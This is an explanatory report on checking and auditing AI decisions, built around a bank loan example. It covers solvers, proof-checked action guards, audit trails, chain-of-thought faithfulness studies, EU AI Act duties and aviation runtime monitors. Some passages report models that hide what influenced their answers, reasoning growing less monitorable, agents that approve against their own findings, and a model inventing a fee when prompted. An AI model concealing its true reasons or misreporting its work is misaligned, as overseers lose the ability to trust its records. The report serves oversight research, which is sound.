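If an operator kept only a random 179 of the judge's 671 approvals, on average 13 would be wrong and 166 right, giving a soundness of 99.2% and a recall of 14.7%. That is nearly what the service achieved with its translations and solver. On these figures, the case for the service has to rest on other advantages, such as its explanations and the option of vetting the rules.

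Requiring three matching translations instead of using one removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 right ones. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, this is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is at least about nine times as harmful as withholding a right answer. In a regulated business, it may well be more harmful than that. But the withheld answers still need attention. Per 1,000 answers like these, the service would approve 106 and withhold 894, of which 570 would be right.

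### "Up to 99%"

Byron Cook, an Amazon vice-president and one of the paper's authors, told Werner in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* that the service "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". In the main test, the service judged 42.4% of answers correctly, and 94.4% of the answers it approved were right. Only soundness was above 99%, and soundness is not very informative without recall. A bank manager could easily mistake Cook's 99% for either of the first two figures. "Up to" also makes the figure a best case, when a bank would want a minimum.

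The published results come from the vendor, which also ran the competing methods, though the paper openly reports the low recall. The altered questions aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. But the service is on sale, and customers can try it on their own policies with answers that their staff have already judged. Those answers would also be more realistic than the altered ones, which An and colleagues concede may not resemble the mistakes that chatbots make in practice.

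### What vetting and feedback add

An and colleagues studied vetting on Ryanair's refund policy, using 62 test questions and statements. With the unvetted rules, the service approved 13 answers, two of them wrongly. After several person-hours of vetting, it approved 20, all correctly, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. The improvement in both measures is encouraging, but no errors in 20 approvals is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%. The people vetting the rules had also used about two-thirds of the tests as they worked.

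The case study shows the kind of mistake that vetting can find. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translation turned both passages into rules without connecting them, so a passenger refused boarding both qualified and didn't qualify for a refund. When a test question described such a passenger, the service returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules.

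Vetting becomes harder as a policy grows. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. An expert who spent two minutes on each rule would need about 49 hours to read them once, and would still have to work out how the rules interact.

People can also misread formal rules. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested this with policies that control who may open which files in a cloud system. They asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to compare two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same access. The hardest sub-task was to say which files had become inaccessible. Only 16 participants (39%) correctly answered "none" from the raw code, compared with 38 (93%) with a readable summary.

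The summary was a short search pattern, such as one matching all the music files in a folder. To produce it, the tool first computed exactly which files a policy allows. A language model then shortened that description, and the tool measured how closely the short version matched the exact one. If the match was too poor, the tool showed the exact version. All participants worked from the raw code before using the tool on the same policies, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers estimate that practice alone could have raised the score to 28 or 29 out of 41.

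A bank shouldn't ask a language model to explain the bank's rules instead. In the same research, reasoning models described policies fluently and consistently, but correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a particular request only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The service can also send its findings back to the chatbot, which revises its answer and resubmits it. On vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service classified as valid from 9% to 46%. The scenarios attached to "satisfiable" findings helped most, because they identified the condition the chatbot had left out. In the park example, the chatbot could change its answer to "$35.40 is not enough unless you buy 15 credits".

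The rise to 46% doesn't prove that the extra approvals were right, since each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. On the ConditionalQA-logic questions, up to ten rounds of revision raised approvals from 10.5% to 23.6%. When two other judges checked the revised answers, one rejected about 43% of those the service had approved, and the other about 26%. But in the main test these judges also rejected 68% and 29% of valid answers, so their rejections don't show how many approvals were wrong. The results were clearer on 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer, where the service ended up approving an answer to only one, while the other methods approved between nine and 14.

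Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and every revision needs another check. That may be acceptable for a loan enquiry, but it is a long wait in a live conversation.

### Where errors remain

Because the solver reasons correctly from the formulas it receives, most mistakes come from the formulas. In the park example, the result depends on what "final expense" means. The researchers applied the 10% tax to what the visitor spends, which is $32.125 if she buys credits. If the tax applies to the full fee of $38.125 instead, she pays $35.94, no choice of credits is enough, and the answer "No, $35.40 is not enough" becomes valid. If all three translators or the policy's author made the same wrong choice, the solver would prove the wrong answer.

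The check on Maria's application has the same weakness. If the models translate "your income is $4,200" as total deposits, the finding is "satisfiable" and someone looks into the family help. If they translate it as countable income, the finding is "valid", because 38% is below the limit. The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts, but it doesn't have the bank statement that could show that those facts are wrong.

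An and colleagues list tables of numbers, cross-references, unstated assumptions and unclear pronouns as particular difficulties. The solver will approve answers that follow from the bank's policy even if that policy is out of date or conflicts with the law.

Cook told Werner that one of the biggest challenges is getting groups of people to agree on rules and what they mean. Laws often contain contradictions that nobody notices until people try to settle on one interpretation. Vetting can expose such a contradiction, but someone with authority has to decide how to resolve it. Ryanair's policy says passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether that includes people who took the delayed flight, and a software engineer shouldn't decide that for the airline.

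Lawmakers sometimes leave terms such as "reasonable" vague on purpose, so that courts and officials can deal with situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose a rule lets the bank count irregular income if it is "reasonably likely to continue". The person formalising the rule could replace this test with a requirement for six consecutive monthly payments. That is easy to check, but it changes the rule and would exclude a teacher who is paid for ten months of the year. Alternatively, the formal rules could contain a yes-or-no variable called "likely to continue". This keeps the original meaning, but a person or a language model must supply the value, and the solver can only check the steps that follow.

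Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept this limit and give up formal proof. Their system breaks a policy into narrow questions for small language models and combines the replies with ordinary code. Under one test policy, a support chatbot should escalate when a customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. A model decides whether two messages concern the same problem, and code can do the counting. With one of the smallest models tested, the system scored between 78% and 87% on four tasks. Over five runs of one task, its verdicts changed on 5% to 7% of cases with two open-weight models, against 26% and 37% for two leading reasoning models that judged the whole policy at once. A strong language model labelled many of the training examples, so its misreadings could end up in the system. Both researchers work for Plurai, a company in this business.

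### Checking each step of the reasoning

Automated Reasoning checks test whether an answer follows from the policy, regardless of how the chatbot reached it. A right answer can still rest on a bad argument, as in *TRUST*'s example of two chains of clinical reasoning. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriCoT, a system that checks the written reasoning one step at a time. Most of the team works for Amazon.

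In their example, a rule grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, Bob. A model concludes in four steps that he qualified in 2023, and VeriCoT checks each one:

1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob." The question says so, and VeriCoT records it as a premise.
2. "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023." This doesn't follow from the first step alone, so a language model proposes a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.
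3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies." The rule covers everyone under 21, so this narrower statement follows from it.
4. "Charlie qualifies." This follows from the earlier steps.

VeriCoT flags a step that it can't translate, that contradicts what it has already established, or that lacks adequate support. The last two are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the age premise, but that premise is only that he is at most 18, so he could be 15 or younger. Strictly, the step is unsupported, much as the park answer was satisfiable and not invalid.

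With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, only 15.2% of the reasoning chains on tax-law questions passed the check. The final answer was right in 87.0% of those, compared with 80.0% of all answers. On biomedical questions, 25.3% passed, and 84.3% of those had the right answer, compared with 81.4% overall. Passing is therefore modest evidence that an answer is right, and most right answers come with reasoning that does not pass.

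VeriCoT's weak point is the premises that a model supplies. If the model proposed that regular deposits count as income, every step of a wrong approval for Maria could follow logically. VeriCoT uses another language model to judge whether premises are acceptable, but that model could make the same mistake. A human reviewer could still spot the false premise in the list of premises far more quickly than by reading the whole file.

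### Checking actions against proved rules

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each action before it reaches the business software, using rules written in Lean, the proof language used for the open conjectures. The rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that the customer has confirmed the exact change. If evidence is missing or malformed, the system blocks the action.

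Sankar and colleagues proved that the program enforcing the rules always agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. This excludes a type of bug that ordinary testing could miss. They did not prove that the rules match the written policy. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, and the researchers state that the proofs can't catch mistakes made at that stage.

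Researchers tested LeanGuard on simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms, with five Qwen models. Without it, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it, they carried out none. This follows from the design, because the same rules define forbidden actions and block them. As a more independent measure, a language model compared the agents' actions with the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% when LeanGuard was running and explained its refusals to the agent. Some of the remaining flags were the language model's mistakes, and others involved requirements that the researchers hadn't formalised. Task success hardly changed, at 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it.

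In a second test, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks on the agents from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The size of this drop depended on the permissions. The researchers had allowed the agents only to read data, so tasks that involved changing anything failed. In telecoms, where the legitimate tasks needed no changes, the success rate stayed at about 75%. LeanGuard also doesn't check what the agent writes to the customer. Attacks whose harm lay in the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. A bank would need to check both answers and actions, and would need a rule for deciding from the two results whether the agent may proceed.

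### The case for symbolic certification

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a symbolic program, such as a solver, should check every output from an AI system before it reaches the user. They limit the claim to tasks where the rules are strict and can be written down, checking an answer is easier than finding one, and breaking a rule has serious consequences.

Their main evidence comes from Sudoku. A neural network called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% when the puzzles started with fewer digits filled in. A newer network solved only 89.5% of the harder puzzles, even with a vote among 4,096 attempts at each. Checking a finished grid takes less than a millionth of a second, so a system can check every solution from the network and use a conventional solver when one fails. The system then never returns an invalid grid.

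Kong and colleagues also distinguish high average accuracy from a guarantee about a single answer. Even if a network is right 99.9% of the time, a user can't know from that figure whether a particular answer is right, but can find out by checking it against the rules.

They think the strongest objection is that larger models will eventually follow the rules without help, just as general-purpose learning has overtaken hand-written methods in many other fields. They reply that GPT-5 solved only 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants, that theory implies some errors will always remain, and that it makes more sense to run a cheap check than to use a huge model for the same job. The first reply is already dated, because GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The theoretical result shows that errors exist, but they might be too rare to matter. The cost argument is the most durable, because even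 a very good model benefits from a check that costs almost nothing to run.

Another objection, that real rules are messier than Sudoku, matters more for written policies. Kong and colleagues answer that a system can enforce the strict rules symbolically and leave the rest to a neural network, and that partial certification is better than none. That is sensible for the bank's 40% limit. They also count a language model that translates text for a sound solver as an example of their approach. But Sudoku rules need no translation from prose. The solver's guarantee covers the formulas, not the translation of customers' English questions into them, and all ten of the wrong approvals in Amazon's main test had passed a solver.

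An and colleagues expect better language models to produce better translations, which would raise the service's recall. The same models might also make better judges, which need no formal rules. A bank choosing between the service and a judge could run both on the same few hundred answers from its own customers and compare how many wrong answers each approves when both approve the same number.

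## Records of reasoning and what an auditor can learn from them

A solver can show that a decision follows from a set of rules and facts, but it can't show what led the tool to that decision. Suppose the bank rejects Maria's application and tells her that money from her sister doesn't count as income. Maria suspects the tool marked her down for her address, which is printed on every statement, and complains to the regulator. The regulator sends an auditor, who asks the bank for its audit trail.

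### Four kinds of audit trail

People use the term "audit trail" for records that answer quite different questions.

| Record | What the bank keeps | What the auditor can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Times, versions, actions and names | When the tool ran, and who released the rejection | Why the tool recommended rejection |
| Replayable record | Everything needed to run the case again | Whether the tool would reject Maria again, and whether a different address would change that | Whether the policy required a rejection |
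| Written explanation | The model's own account of its answer | Which reason the model gave | Whether that reason determined the answer |
| Checkable proof | Rules and facts as formulas, with each step of the derivation | Whether the rejection follows from the policy and the recorded facts | Whether the facts are right, and what influenced the model |

Only a replay tests Maria's suspicion directly. The auditor would run her file as it was, then again with only the address changed to one in another district. A proof could still show that the rejection was correct under the policy, because her payments are 44% of her countable income and she would be rejected wherever she lived. But the proof for her file wouldn't reveal whether the tool uses addresses to decide other people's applications.

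### What a useful record contains

For each decision, Chandrasekaran's model stores an identifier for the input, the model version, the probability of each answer, the threshold in force and the final routing. An auditor could use this to work out why a file with 93% confidence went to an underwriter. But the record names no reviewer, and an identifier is useless if the bank has deleted the statement it points to. A disputed loan needs more:

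| Field | Entry for Maria | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The photographed statements as the tool received them | Whether the senders' names were visible |
| Sources | Copies of the credit file and the policy, with dates | Whether the tool used an outdated file |
| Versions | Model, instructions, rules and threshold | Which system to rerun |
| Checks | The result of every check, including "did not run" | Whether a check passed or crashed |
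| Reviewer | Name, time spent, and what the screen showed | Whether anyone read the file before approving |
| Outcome | The tool's recommendation, the final decision and the letter | Whether a person changed the recommendation |

Zabolotnii's contract asks for similar evidence at every step of a task.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody edited the record after Maria complained. Seck's system guards against this with a chain of fingerprints:

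h₀ = a fixed starting value

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by entry i)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 64-character string, or fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. If an employee later changes the reviewer's name in entry 5, the stored fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails there.

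An employee who controls the whole file could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 5 onwards, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

### Why a replay may fail

A language model's output depends partly on chance, so a single rerun proves little. If the tool rejects Maria in seven of ten reruns with her own address and in four of ten with another, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the counts were 70 and 40 out of 100 reruns each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

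Developers can reduce this variation by making the model always choose the most likely fragment and by fixing the starting point of its random number generator. Answers from a hosted model may still vary, because the way the vendor's computers group requests affects tiny rounding differences. If the live tool ran with randomness on, a replay with it off tests a different set-up from the one that rejected Maria.

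The vendor may also have withdrawn or altered the model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated an earlier test of how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges what influenced its answers. The rate was 39% in the earlier test and 74.8% in Young's. The two tests may have used different versions of the model under the same name, though differences in scoring could explain part of the gap. A bank can rule out changes by the vendor by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model.

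Source documents change too. By the time the auditor arrives, the credit bureau will have updated Maria's file and the bank may have revised its policy. The bank can solve this by saving copies, but those copies contain a lot of personal data, such as the medical bills listed in Maria's statements and the name of her sister, who never applied for a loan.

EU data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it and lets people ask for its deletion, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. Blacking out names would remove information needed to check the rejection, which depends on who sent the $600. Seck's system can replace personal details before they reach the model and keep a key that lets human reviewers restore them, but the bank then has to protect the key as carefully as the original data.

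Deleting an entry would also break the chain of fingerprints. To avoid this, the bank can store the statements separately and put only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete the statements without breaking the chain, but nobody can replay the case afterwards. The bank therefore has to decide how long decisions must stay replayable, which may be longer for rejections that applicants are disputing.

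### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. If this text showed what determined the answer, the auditor could read it instead of replaying the decision.

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that an expert prefers B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which it does.

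Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two models in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models in March 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or 29% of those given with a hint.

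Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged hints that invited sycophancy less often than most, at 53.9%, and they acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%.

The reliability of these rates depends on how the cases are scored. In related work, Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance on hints about an expert's or user's opinion.

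A bank that stores only a model's final answers would probably lose much of what the reasoning could reveal. In Young's study, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. These figures don't measure faithfulness, because a model can mention a hint and then dismiss it. A bank can't always keep the full reasoning, since some vendors provide only a summary.

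Even a full record of a model's reasoning may be misleading. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal numbers and found that some settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning. However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length acknowledge influences on their answers significantly more often than ordinary models. The reasoning these models write is therefore better evidence than an ordinary model's explanation, though it is still incomplete.

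For Maria's auditor, a mention of her address in the working would be a good reason to investigate. The absence of one is harder to interpret. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% suspicion that the address influenced the tool, and suppose the model never mentions an address that had no influence. By Bayes' rule, if the model acknowledges real influences with probability f, then

suspicion after finding no mention = (1 − f) / (2 − f)

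The suspicion falls only to 38% with the lowest rate in Young's study, and to 9% with the highest. The calculation also assumes that rates from exam questions with planted hints carry over to loan files, which nobody has shown. Rerunning the file with another address would be more informative.

Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful as models improve. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue.

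### Recording each step as the system works

Seck's system divides a case into nine kinds of step, such as retrieving documents, checking rules and challenging the conclusion, rather than relying on one long explanation. Each kind of step has a fixed output format, and the software adds the result to the chained record. When a model chooses the next step, the software records the choice and the stated reason before running the step. An auditor could see, for example, that the tool had classified Maria's income before it retrieved the policy.

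Ordinary code computes some of the quality measures in the record, such as the share of applicable rules that the system checked. A model can't raise these measures by reporting high confidence. But a model still writes most of the content of each step, so the doubts about faithfulness apply to these shorter texts too.

In Seck's test on 11 insurance appeals, the right answer could be to overturn the insurer's refusal to approve treatment, uphold it, overturn it in part, or send it back because the insurer's notice was defective. The two simpler agents, both based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the same documents as the full system. One worked in a single pass, and the other wrote a plan first.

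The case-by-case table marks 9 answers as correct for the full system and 5 and 4 for the simpler agents. Each count is one lower than the total Seck reports. The full system sent 7 of the 11 cases to a person, including both that it got wrong. Choosing seven cases at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system can identify its own errors. Seck also chose the cases to expose weaknesses that the design addresses. The full system took at least five minutes on each appeal with a published time, while the simpler agents took less than a minute and a half.

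The two simpler agents were biased towards approval. Of their 13 wrong answers in the table, 11 completely overturned the insurer's refusal, although they had been instructed that upholding a refusal was just as valid as overturning it. In one case, the patient hadn't tried enough medication to qualify. Both agents found that the criteria weren't met and still approved the treatment, one of them after writing about 19,000 characters of analysis.

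These cases show that a record can contain sound reasoning followed by a decision that contradicts it, so an auditor who read only the analysis would have found nothing wrong. Eleven cases and one older model are not enough evidence to show how common this bias is.

A detailed record also doesn't make a system repeatable. Seck says in one place that an appeal took 15 steps and in another that the same appeal took 18, presumably because the figures come from separate runs. The chain can protect the record of each run, but an auditor can't tell from it which path the system would take next time.

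### Auditing the reasoning without the right answer

Software can check whether a model's reasoning contradicts its decision even when nobody knows the right answer. RAudit, published by Chang and Geng in January 2026, uses an AI auditor to score a model's reasoning from 0 to 1 on whether the conclusion follows, whether evidence supports each claim, whether the model considered alternatives, and whether the evidence suits the kind of causal claim the model makes.

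In one example, Llama 3.3 added 20 and 25, got 45, and then answered 50 because the user had suggested it. The auditor pointed out that the working and the answer didn't match, without saying which was right, and the model changed its answer to 45.

RAudit can also monitor several agents as they discuss a case. If their answers converge while the evidence they cite overlaps less and less, the software treats the agreement as suspicious. If they reason well but still disagree, it issues its informed refusal, which names the missing evidence.

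Chang and Geng tested the audit on 1,000 short problems about cause and effect, each containing a trap, such as two events that share a hidden cause. Depending on the model, the auditor detected 77% to 91% of the errors, but about half of the detected errors remained after the model revised its answer. Accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and fell by 2.2 points for GPT-4o.

Every starting accuracy score and change in the published table equals a whole number of cases out of 226, which suggests that Chang and Geng calculated them on 226 problems, not 1,000. If so, the margins of error are about twice as wide as stated, and the fall for GPT-4o in particular could be due to chance.

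Detecting an error is useful even if the model can't correct it, because the bank can send the file to an underwriter. But the results depend heavily on the auditor. GPT-4o counted 30 more answers corrected than spoiled in a set of responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the newer GPT-5.2 counted 11 more spoiled than corrected in the same set.

In 51 of the problems, no form of audit helped any of the models, because their reasoning was consistent but wrong. Such an audit would also pass Maria's file if the tool had counted her sister's transfer as income.

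The wording of an audit can also create false explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly calculated that some property fees exceeded a budget by $9,500. When a politely worded audit suggested that it might have missed a setup fee, the model invented one that wasn't in the problem and changed its answer to $11,403. A human auditor who asks the bank's tool, "Did you reject her because of her address?" could get an equally unreliable admission.

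### What the EU AI Act requires

In the EU, some of these records will become a legal duty. The EU AI Act (2024) classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Articles 12 to 15 set requirements for such systems:

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system can automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation | Which fields to log for most systems |
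| 13, transparency | Instructions state the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and oversight measures, and explain how to interpret its logs where relevant | How detailed the limits must be |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it | How many reviewers and how much time they need |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs at an appropriate level throughout its life, and its instructions declare the accuracy figures | What level is appropriate |

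Seck cites the Act's logging duty in arguing that institutions need a record of the reasoning as it happens. Article 12, which sets that duty, requires a log of events but not a replayable record, a chain of thought or a proof. It lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Those systems must log when someone used them, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

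Other articles generally require logs to be kept for at least six months, though financial and data protection law can change what a bank must keep. Six months would be far too short for a dispute that begins when Maria's loan would have ended.

The duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so a bank that uses AI to assess credit has eight months less to comply than a maker of diagnostic software.

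Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of what the articles leave open. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards on subjects including logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A company can use its own method instead, but if it follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, it is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

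The standards most relevant to Maria's auditor are unfinished. CEN and CENELEC released their draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by June. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, an official list of standards, still shows the European drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight as under development. It shows a standard for quality management systems as published, and Digital Policy Alert says the standards bodies adopted it in July. That standard covers how a company organises its work, so it doesn't specify which fields to log for Maria.

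CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets the standards bodies publish sooner by skipping the final vote if the first consultation on a draft goes well. They then leave the comments for the next version, so a field that a bank reports as missing may not appear in the first published standard. A bank building its tool now has to choose which fields to log before the logging standard is final. If it doesn't log which model version handles each application, it can't add that record later.

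## Aviation: assurance of systems with learned components

Software that flies an aircraft needs checks that take effect within seconds, before an error causes a crash, whereas an auditor can examine a loan decision years after the bank made it. Aerospace engineers have a method for providing such checks that doesn't require them to understand everything the software does.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes run time assurance, in which engineers add a monitor and a simpler backup controller to the aircraft's primary controller. The primary controller may be a person, ordinary software or a neural network, which is a program that learned its behaviour from data. The monitor lets the primary controller's commands through while they are safe, and the backup takes over when they aren't. In one version, the Simplex architecture, the monitor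 switches control completely from one controller to the other. It can switch back once the aircraft is safe and stable, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

The backup can be simple because it only has to keep the aircraft out of danger, not fly efficiently or complete the mission. Engineers therefore have a much better chance of proving that it works, and they don't need to repeat the proof when the primary controller changes. At Maria's bank, by contrast, a new model invalidates the tests behind the confidence threshold.

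Hobbs and colleagues caution that the proof uses a mathematical model of the aircraft and fails if the real aircraft behaves too differently from the model. They also caution that runtime assurance is meant to add to people's confidence in the primary controller, so it doesn't justify using one that nobody trusts.

### One switching decision

When a gate fails, the bank can hold Maria's application, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches to the backup at the edge of this region.

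Suppose a delivery drone must stay at least 30 metres above the ground. It is descending at 20 metres per second, its top speed, and the backup can slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second. The drone needs this much height to stop:

speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The backup can therefore succeed only if it takes over at 70 metres or higher. But the monitor checks the altitude every half-second, and the drone falls another 10 metres between checks. The rule becomes:

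switch if altitude < 30 + 40 + 10 = 80 metres

In this example, a drone must stay at least 30 metres up, descends 10 metres between checks, and needs 40 metres to stop once the backup takes over. The backup must therefore take over by 70 metres, so the monitor adds a 10-metre margin and switches at any check below 80. If it waited at 79 metres, the backup would take over at 69 and stop the drone at 29, a metre too low. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin, from the time between checks and the fastest rate at which the system's state can change.

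The right altitude for switching to the backup depends on speed. At 5 metres per second, the drone needs only 2.5 metres to stop, so a monitor that always switched at 80 metres would interrupt many harmless descents. Real designs also need a margin for wind, sensor errors and any delay before the backup responds. A larger margin makes a crash less likely but takes control from the primary controller more often.

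### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with such a system in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. With the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, the pilot is the primary controller, but if the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. One of Air Combat Command's requirements is that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision, so the designers faced the same trade-off as with the drone.

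Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016 in which a system that only sounded an alarm would have depended on an unconscious pilot to respond. The student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, and his instructor called him three times by radio. Auto GCAS then recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

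Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither source says when its count was made, so one may be older. DefenceTalk reports that before the system existed, the Air Force had 34 F-16 collisions with the ground between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

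Although both counts come from organisations that developed the system, they are good evidence that the backup works in real emergencies. Calculating its failure rate would also require the number of times it should have acted and didn't. The laboratory says it can prevent 98% of such crashes, but this is a developer's estimate. The F-16's primary controller is a human, so the record supports the general method more than its use with AI. The case for extending it to AI is that the monitor works the same way whether a human or an AI is flying.

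### Confidence in the architecture

Bloomfield and Rushby make that case for AI more generally. Testing alone can't show that critical aircraft software is safe enough, whether or not it uses AI. With conventional software, engineers can also study the design until they are, say, 95% confident that it contains no faults. If the software then runs for n hours without failure, they can predict about 10n more hours without failure, whereas testing alone would give only an even chance of another n. A 10,000-hour test can therefore support the first 100,000 hours of service, and that experience helps to justify the next period. Engineers can't do this with a neural network because nobody understands its internal workings well enough to have that initial 95% confidence.

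Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want confidence in a system to rest on its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together and which can override others. They divide an AI system into perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings, and action, which uses that picture to decide what to do. Engineers can often guard the action part with ordinary software, but how much protection this gives depends on where that software gets its own picture of the surroundings.

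Their example of a good guard keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the edge. Neither uses AI, so engineers can assure the guard by established methods.

A self-driving car is harder to safeguard. A guard can check the planned route against a list of nearby people and vehicles, but if the list comes from AI perception, a flawless guard can still approve a route through a pedestrian. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard using the same information would have predicted it no better.

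A guard that doesn't use AI may be too crude. Automatic emergency braking can prevent some forward collisions, but one study that Bloomfield and Rushby cite sorts human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. The main system also has to take the guard into account, because a safe but tight manoeuvre might trigger the brakes.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers, as nuclear power stations do. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. Shutdowns are expensive, and the second system makes them rarer. In a car, an AI system focused on safety could be the second layer, with a conventional backup behind it. This works only if engineers can build an adequate backup without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that for much of driving, engineers may have to choose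 between a crude guard they can assure and a better one they can't.

### When two layers fail together

A developer without a conventional backup might hope that two AI layers would be enough. By the rule of three, a claim of at most one failure in a million demands needs about three million demands in a row without a failure. At 1,000 demands a day, that takes more than eight years. A claim of one failure in a thousand needs only 3,000. It is tempting to test each layer 3,000 times and multiply the results:

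1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This is correct only if the two layers fail independently. The general formula is

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

Suppose both layers use cameras to spot other aircraft, and both have trouble only in strong glare, which affects one demand in 200. In glare, each layer misses one aircraft in five. Each layer then fails once in 1,000 demands overall, as its developer claims. Even if their misses within the glare are unrelated, the chance that both fail is

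1/200 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/5,000

That is 200 times the rate that simple multiplication gives. If both layers miss exactly the same aircraft, the second layer adds no protection and the pair fails once in 1,000 demands.

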